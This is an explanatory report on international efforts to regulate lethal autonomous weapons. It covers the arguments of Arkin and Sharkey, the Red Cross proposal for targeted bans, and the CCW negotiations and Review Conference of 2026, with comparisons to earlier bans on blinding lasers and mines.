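Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might eventually commit fewer war crimes than people do. He made the case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of work for the US Army. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger after a friend's death. Arkin also thought that a machine could avoid the "scenario fulfilment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes.

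Evidence about soldiers' behavior gives the argument some support. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The entry also quotes Gordon Johnson, an official at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

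Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that sits between the weapon and the software that plans attacks. It first compares a proposed attack with a list of prohibitions and obligations that people have written from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The attack can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and an obligation requires it. The governor then estimates the damage to nearby civilians and objects, and searches for a weapon or firing position that would keep that damage acceptable. If it finds none, the robot does not fire. In a simulation based on a real incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked an attack on a gathering of fighters because they were in a cemetery.

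Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought that this design took the hardest part, identification, for granted. The governor can apply a rule about cemeteries or civilians only if something has first identified them. Sharkey argued in several papers from 2008 onwards that no sensor could reliably identify civilians. He added that the legal definition is little help to a programmer, because the First Additional Protocol defines civilians mainly as people who are not members of armed forces.

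Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is to reduce harm, for instance by choosing a smaller warhead, and software can help do this. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies the remaining harm. He saw no way to measure this and thought a responsible person had to decide it.

Some of Sharkey's technical objections are now out of date. In 2008 computers could barely tell a person from a tree in poor light, while current AI models can describe a photograph of soldiers with their hands up and explain what the gesture probably means. But even a better model cannot detect an intention that leaves no visible sign, or determine how much a bridge matters to next week's plan, so his argument about the hard problem still largely holds. Arkin never claimed that the technology was ready. He later supported a moratorium until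 machines could do at least as well as soldiers, which puts him closer to his critics than most accounts suggest.

States have written something like Arkin's argument into one treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets. The treaty exempts a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The negotiators treated a sensor that selects a vehicle as a safeguard because the alternative was to spread explosives over the whole field.

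A comparison between machines and soldiers would need to give both the same scenes and the same information. People other than the machine's designers should choose the scenes, which should include wounded men, people trying to surrender, and civilians carrying things that look like weapons. The soldiers would need to be tired and under pressure, since fear is the main reason to expect them to do badly. The trial would also have to count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets, because a machine that never fires would make no wrongful attacks but would miss every target.

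The test would also have to be large. If a weapon makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent encounters, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 encounters without an error, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to wars that resembled the test. No public trial has made this comparison.

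The trial should include a third competitor, a soldier who operates the weapon remotely with the machine's advice. That soldier is in no danger either, so the benefit Arkin expected from removing self-preservation does not require removing the person. If the remote operator did as well as the machine, Arkin's case would apply only when there was no communications link or no time to use it.

### Is existing law enough?

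Russia thinks existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. He saw large advantages in the weapons, accepted that human control was important, and wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

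The view that existing law is enough is more defensible than its critics tend to admit. If a munition kills civilians because its user was careless about the target profile, the attack is already unlawful. Even Human Rights Watch complained that the prohibitions in an earlier negotiating draft largely repeated existing law. A treaty that restates the rules would not by itself protect anyone.

New rules could add clear limits that apply before anyone is hurt. Most countries forbid dangerous driving and also set speed limits, because it is easier to agree that a car was speeding than that its driver was careless. The drawback is that such limits apply even where the risk is low. A speed limit applies on an empty road at night, and a ban on weapons that target people would apply on a stretch of front line that all civilians had left.

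Leaving the details to each state works badly because states read the law differently. Austria warned the September meeting of "a myriad of national approaches". The United States, which is not pressing for a treaty, said more work was needed on how the existing rules apply to these weapons and on when a state should review a modified one. Article 36 doesn't resolve these differences, because it lets each state review its own weapons and keep the results secret. India was concerned instead that new rules might stigmatise useful technology and overlook the greater danger some states face.

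### How could anyone verify a ban?

Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which inspectors can count in satellite images. A lawful drone with a pilot and an unlawful one without may differ only in a software setting, so an owner could show inspectors the lawful version and install the other afterwards. Inspectors could catch this only by repeatedly examining the software on every weapon, and few armed forces would let a rival read the code that controls their weapons.

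In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Each state would keep a sealed record of every strike, including the video and the operator's commands. It would also compute a hash of the record and lodge it with an international body. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the record. If someone later complained about the strike, the state would produce the full record and inspectors would compute the hash again. A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the state lodged the hash.

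This would protect military secrets until a dispute arose. But a matching hash cannot show that the state made an honest record in the first place, and a state could choose not to lodge a hash for an attack it wanted to hide. The scheme would also work poorly where jamming stops a drone from sending its record home before it explodes.

An unverifiable treaty can still have some effect. Armies that intend to obey the law would not buy, train with or export the banned weapon, and their lawyers would object if they tried. But relying on voluntary compliance alone is dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. A state that feared similar cheating would want to keep its own autonomous weapons in reserve. The lack of verification is therefore a stronger objection to banning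 a decisive weapon than a marginal one.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. It proposes two bans and a set of restrictions. The first ban covers weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second covers weapons that target people directly. All others would have to meet several conditions:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature.
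- Their users must limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many times they strike.
- Their users may activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise they must destroy or disable themselves.

The text under negotiation in August 2026 lacked two of these elements, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording to add them. One sentence would forbid developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The other sentence would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives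 by nature. The ICRC gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes.

It also considered uses beyond the battlefield. Once weapons that target people exist, police forces might use them, even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. A treaty would not prevent all of this, since a criminal can modify a commercial drone, but a ban on development would leave fewer finished weapons to steal or copy.

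The table shows how the proposal would apply to a ship's gun in automatic mode, a munition that searches for radars to attack, and a border sentry that fires at people by itself.

| Proposed rule | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Border sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Yes, on the open sea | Yes, if its users know which radars are in the area | Doubtful, because people behave in so many ways |
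| Does not target people | Passes | Passes, although a radar's crew may die | Fails |
| Military objects by nature | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Limited time, area and number of strikes | Passes if the crew uses it only under threat | A search of nine hours may be too long | Small area, but it may run for years |
| No civilians present | Usually passes at sea, but not in a harbour | Depends on where it searches | Fails if civilians can reach the fence |
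| Supervision, or self-destruction | Passes | Needs a link or a way to destroy itself | Could pass if a guard watches |

The sentry is the clearest case, because it would be illegal in automatic mode however well it worked. A gun that a soldier fires by joystick would remain lawful, because a person selects the target. A ban on weapons "designed" to target people might also require the maker of the Super aEgis II to remove the gun's automatic mode rather than just restrict it. Since a border guard usually has time to decide, the ban's main burden on an army would be paying the guards' wages.

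The munition could still attack air defences in a desert or at sea, but not in a city. Its users might have to shorten the search or divide the area, which would require more munitions.

Taken literally, the rule about civilians would forbid using an automatic interceptor to protect a city, since civilians live there. Iron Dome was built for this purpose. Falling debris from an interception is dangerous, but usually less so than the rocket. The proposal would be more convincing if it made an exception for weapons that engage only incoming rockets, missiles and shells.

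Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would reduce military effectiveness much more. Both armies in Ukraine move much of their supplies in vans and pickup trucks, which are military objectives only by use. A drone could no longer search for these vehicles by itself, although a pilot could still mark one before the link failed. The rule would also have prohibited the attack on the filling station in Zaporizhzhia, if the drone selected its own target. Existing law already prohibited that attack unless the station was serving Ukrainian forces in some way.

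The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Even in the best counterexample, a stretch of trenches with no civilians for miles, the weapon would encounter wounded soldiers and soldiers who wanted to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots saw their gestures and led them across the lines. A drone programmed to hit anyone it finds would have killed them. A machine that could reliably recognise surrender would weaken the ICRC's legal argument considerably, but the ban would remain in force.

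Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Days earlier, a conference in Geneva had ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of early action often point to the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and cancelled it that month. A Chinese company had offered a similar weapon for sale. No army had used such weapons widely, and none has since. The ICRC argues that full compliance was possible because nobody had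 to give up a weapon already in service.

The protocol was also narrow. It left armies free to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and they have kept developing all of these. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would similarly allow software that finds missiles and tanks. This is the most useful part of the comparison, because it shows that a ban need not hold back a whole technology.

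In other respects the two cases are very different. Blinding lasers could do little for armies that a rifle could not, but autonomous guidance lets a drone keep working when a jammer cuts its link, and both sides in Ukraine badly want that ability. The laser ban also concerns an injury that doctors can recognise, whereas wounds from an autonomous drone look the same as those from a piloted one. And it is too late to limit autonomous weapons in general before they spread, since automatic air defences are already widespread.

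It may not be too late for the narrower ban. The ICRC says that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and the ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported in August that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield. The ICRC's statement is doubtful if the Ukrainian manufacturer told the truth about the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut. Still, no army is known to depend on weapons that select people by themselves, and such weapons will be harder to give up once an army depends on them.

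Mines are a closer comparison, because a mine also strikes whatever sets it off. In 1907 states agreed that a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. They restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, after anti-personnel mines had killed and maimed civilians for decades, a large majority of states banned them. Casualties then fell sharply, even though the United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they thought they might need the mines. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would face similar pressure from states that border Russia.

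## What have governments agreed?

In September 2026, the parties to the CCW agreed in Geneva on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of principles for using them. Meeting there again in November, they gave themselves two years to draft an "instrument", without deciding whether it will bind anyone. Under the CCW's rules, a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. By December, governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

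### Why one state can block a decision

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols, such as those on blinding lasers and mines. A protocol binds only the states that join it. But the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can prevent the others from adopting a protocol by formally objecting.

The rule also gives each state power over procedure. In March 2022 Russia withheld its agreement to an agenda, so the experts on autonomous weapons could meet only informally. In August 2026 Russia accepted the rules of procedure but said it would treat its agreement as void if any non-governmental group politicised the work or accused a state, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

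Consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the weapons that matter most. But consensus also slows progress. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up unexploded munitions. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated those treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

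### From informal talks to a three-year mandate

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met each spring from 2014 to 2016. A review conference, which the parties hold about every five years, then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Any party can send a delegation, and despite the group's name, many of its members are diplomats.

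In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. They affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that states should consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and should not describe the technology as if it were human. The principles do not define autonomous weapons or ban them.

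Many states tried and failed to get a mandate for treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. In May 2023 the GGE agreed on a somewhat more substantive report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The group also called for limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

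That November the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same draft. The mandate was the group's first to last three years, according to the Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the talks. The parties had asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it needed all three years. It had 30 days of formal meetings.

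The chair, In den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. In *Make It or Break It*, Varella (2025) describes how In den Bosch rewrote the definition mid-session in September 2025, and how delegations discussed further wording from the Red Cross the next day.

### The description in paragraph 25

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At the last recorded meeting that day, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction in which the official date stays the same if talks run past midnight. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished that weekend. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

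Much of the bargaining is on record because the chair explained his changes to delegates on 3 and 4 September. Readers can compare his explanations with the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a draft dated 18 December. Delegates still had work to do on the evening of 4 September, so some wording may have changed after the chair spoke.

The December draft described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target parameters. The description is close to what Lundgren and Wood call the standard view.

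The September text keeps this core but uses the words "is capable of", and the chair told delegates that everything depends on capability. According to a United Nations transcript, the group considered and rejected proposals based on what a weapon was designed for or its primary function. A maker therefore cannot exclude a drone from the category by calling it a surveillance aircraft if it can also select and attack people.

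Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". Israel, South Korea and Greece wanted the description to mention lethal force. Denmark and Belgium worried that this would exclude some weapons, and Denmark added that the law on weapons does not use lethality as a test. Under the compromise, a weapon with the capability still counts when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

### The exception for chosen targets

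In 2026 the group added an exception for weapons where the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". This was meant to leave out guided missiles that a person fires at a chosen tank.

Governments argued at length over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Under the first wording, the exception would apply to a weapon sent after a convoy of twelve lorries, even if the officer who sent it had not looked at each lorry. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred the second, which would have required a person to choose all twelve. The chair kept the first, looser wording.

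Ireland called the exception a loophole because it ignores that an operator's assessment of the target can go out of date. Brazil proposed that people should also have to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. According to another United Nations transcript, China replied that weapons that wait for a passing target have existed since the First World War, and that nobody who lays one can know when it will go off. Brazil's addition would bring many such weapons into the category. Israel argued that the important question is who chooses the target, not when the weapon strikes.

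On 4 September the chair recorded how the group understood the exception. A "specific group" is one that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A category such as "enemy tanks", within which the weapon picks out objects, does not qualify. This closes the largest gap, because otherwise anyone could have called all the tanks in a country a group. His statement does not cover how long an identification remains valid.

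Norway had offered a stricter reading earlier that week, in which the members of a group must share an identity because they are together in space and time, like a convoy moving down a particular road. Under that reading, the swarm that Tan imagines chasing a tank formation would enter the category once the tanks scattered. The chair's explanation doesn't require the members to be together, so a government could still claim that the scattered tanks are the formation its officer chose.

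### Is Phalanx a lethal autonomous weapon?

The Phalanx gun fits the description in automatic mode. The crew can order "hold fire", but the gun can shoot without anyone acting, and watching does not count as intervening. Sailors enter limits on target speed, but specifying characteristics of possible targets does not exempt a weapon. The crew also has not chosen a specific target, because it usually switches the gun to automatic before it knows what will arrive. The designers wanted to stop missiles rather than kill people, but the description depends on what a weapon can do, and the gun can destroy an aircraft with its crew.

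Manual mode is less clear. The gun still has the capability even when a sailor has to press the button. But a sailor who fires at one tracked missile has determined the specific target, so the exception should apply to that shot. A captain might argue that four missiles on the radar are a specific group, and switch to automatic to fire at them. This argument is weak if the gun would also fire at a fifth object that nobody had noticed, such as a returning aircraft.

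The answer would be awkward for Britain, which suggested in 2018 that Phalanx does not select its targets but has since joined the consensus on paragraph 25. It would not make Phalanx illegal, because paragraph 25 only determines which weapons the other paragraphs cover. The December draft also allowed for certain types of weapon to be excluded later, and close-in defences would be obvious candidates.

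### What the group kept, weakened and deleted

Austria told a preparatory meeting later in September that a few delegations had forced "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The table compares the December draft with what the chair and delegations put on record in September.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
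| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator | Same core, with an exception for specific targets and groups | Narrower |
| Use of unlawful weapons | Prohibited | Still prohibited | Restates existing law |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Weaker |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Disputed |
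| Understanding the weapon | Commanders and operators understand it | They can understand it | Weaker |
| Technical qualities | No list | Reliable, predictable and traceable | Stronger |
| Incidents | States must have ways to investigate, report and act | Shortened to the "essence" | Probably weaker |

The draft had three prohibitions on use, all of which already exist in law. The first covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The second covers weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the third forbids attacks on civilians. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for a ban on weapons that target people, as the Red Cross has proposed, but the chair did not mention one when describing the changes.

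The most important deletion was the old paragraph 34, under which states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. But "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter for later negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion.

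Without the paragraph, a state could comply fully with the text and still build and sell a weapon that nobody may lawfully use. Even the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids its members to transfer those weapons. Armenia and India had separately wanted the text to address the risk that weapons are diverted to someone else, and Armenia noted on 3 September that the revised draft still did not mention this risk.

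Progress on technical requirements is mixed. The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable or traceable, but by September the text included all three words. Chile complained, according to another United Nations transcript, that explainability no longer had the same status as the others. This matters less if testers can still predict the weapon's effects. Drafters had also removed the word "realistic" from a passage on simulations, which is more concerning, and at least one delegation asked them to restore it.

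The phrase for the human role changed as well. Britain preferred "control and human judgement", arguing that people exercise judgement while states place controls on their systems. The African Group, represented by Algeria, wanted judgement to come first and guide the control. The new phrase also drops "context-appropriate", which critics of the earlier drafts disliked because it let each state decide what the context required, but it sets no standard in its place. It allows a weapon that nobody watches, provided that people set it up properly, so it is closer to the Pentagon's directive than to a rule requiring approval of each strike.

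The December draft listed ways to exercise that control. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning, make sure someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself, and restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter. In September the chair described part of this list as essentially the language of the 2023 report with clarifications. He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" to make the threshold for changes clearer.

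The draft's list contains no numbers. A Harpy that searches 500 square kilometres for nine hours is limited in area and duration, as is one that searches a single valley for 20 minutes. An army could meet the requirement with limits so wide that they hardly affect how it fights. Figures would be hard to agree on because a limit that suits the open sea would be reckless in a city, but the instrument could set different limits for different surroundings.

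On accountability, the draft repeated the 2019 principle that responsibility stays with people. It required states to keep weapons under a responsible chain of command and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. The chair shortened a provision, apparently this last one, so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". Governments that want to investigate only in secret, or to do very little investigating, will probably find the new wording easier to accept. The chair also adjusted several paragraphs because states have joined different treaties.

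Few delegations were enthusiastic about the result. Norway called it "a razor-thin landing zone" and expected to improve the text later, while South Korea was ready to accept the chair's draft as it stood. France and Portugal reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty. This also explains how the group reached consensus, since governments agree more easily to text that does not oblige them to do anything.

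### Turkey's reservations

Turkey, whose drone maker STM sells the Kargu-2, read out its conditions for joining the consensus. It would accept the text only as a technical reference that creates no new legal obligations. It understands the word "must" in the text to mean duties that a state already has. Turkey has not joined the First Additional Protocol, so it does not accept that it has to review new weapons as the protocol requires, or that the text reflects customary law binding on all states.

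Turkey also told the meeting that, in its reading, references to human control and judgement do not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised, for example in self-protection and navigation. It said that the text should not restrict legitimate research and industry or make anyone share source code or training data. It repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

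Most of these points describe a non-binding text fairly. But the consensus settled little, since Austria wanted to base treaty negotiations on the same paragraphs. Turkey's reading would also allow a munition to search a district for vehicles without a link to an operator, as long as someone had authorised the mission. Existing legal duties would still apply.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

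The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The group had recommended that the conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The ambassador of Peru chaired the committee that handled autonomous weapons.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding treaty, and proposed to negotiate it within a year. A year is short but not unreasonable, since the group already had an agreed text to start from. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

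The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough. It had made clear in September that it wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". China had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether it should lead to a treaty.

The conference ended on 21 November, a day late. It gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group will draft the provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will make that choice only after the drafting is finished.

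Reports differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, and The Guardian name Russia. The Swissinfo report that Ziegler summarises names the United States among the opponents, and JURIST blames both. These accounts are compatible because, under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet if another is sure to object. The United States might not have agreed even if Russia had dropped its objections.

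The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate treaty negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The Swiss have a point, because the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. AFP took a similar view in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). But a state that opposes a treaty can still block one by objecting to a paragraph, to the group's recommendation or to the final decision.

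If the talks fail again, the supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did over mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, but Russia and the United States would probably not take part.

### Counting the supporters

In October 2026, a few weeks before the conference, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. At the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted only 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

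The two figures measure different things. All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, while the CCW has 128 parties. An Assembly resolution needs only a majority and is not binding, so a government can support it just to keep the subject on the agenda. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, although it did not want a treaty. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against that resolution, and by November 2025 the United States was also voting against such resolutions.

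The campaign counted positions on a binding instrument, which is a more demanding question. JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, and being open to talks is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, including 66 CCW parties. Because that count was about a particular text, the rise to 98 does not show that some 28 governments changed their minds in three months.

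Neither number measures military power. A few dozen governments that did not support negotiations could include most of the states that build advanced weapons, and under the CCW's consensus rule any one of them can block a decision.

### Promises outside the CCW

The United States has preferred a voluntary approach. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised version that November. By late 2024 almost 60 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

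The declaration covers all military AI, including software that proposes targets, so it applies to systems like Maven that paragraph 25 leaves out. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train the people who operate them. They also agree to test systems for their intended uses and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These practices are sensible, and many are similar to those in the Pentagon's own directive. But the declaration bans no weapon and has no inspections, and a government can withdraw its support at any time.

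The first version also contained a promise to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version did not. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle when they met in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written summaries.

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released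 after the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent's version would matter a great deal if both governments meant it literally, because a Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode fires without anyone deciding on the particular shot. The two governments may also mean different things by control. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for systems with several extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once started. By that standard, a weapon with a working off switch could count as under human control even if it chose every target itself.
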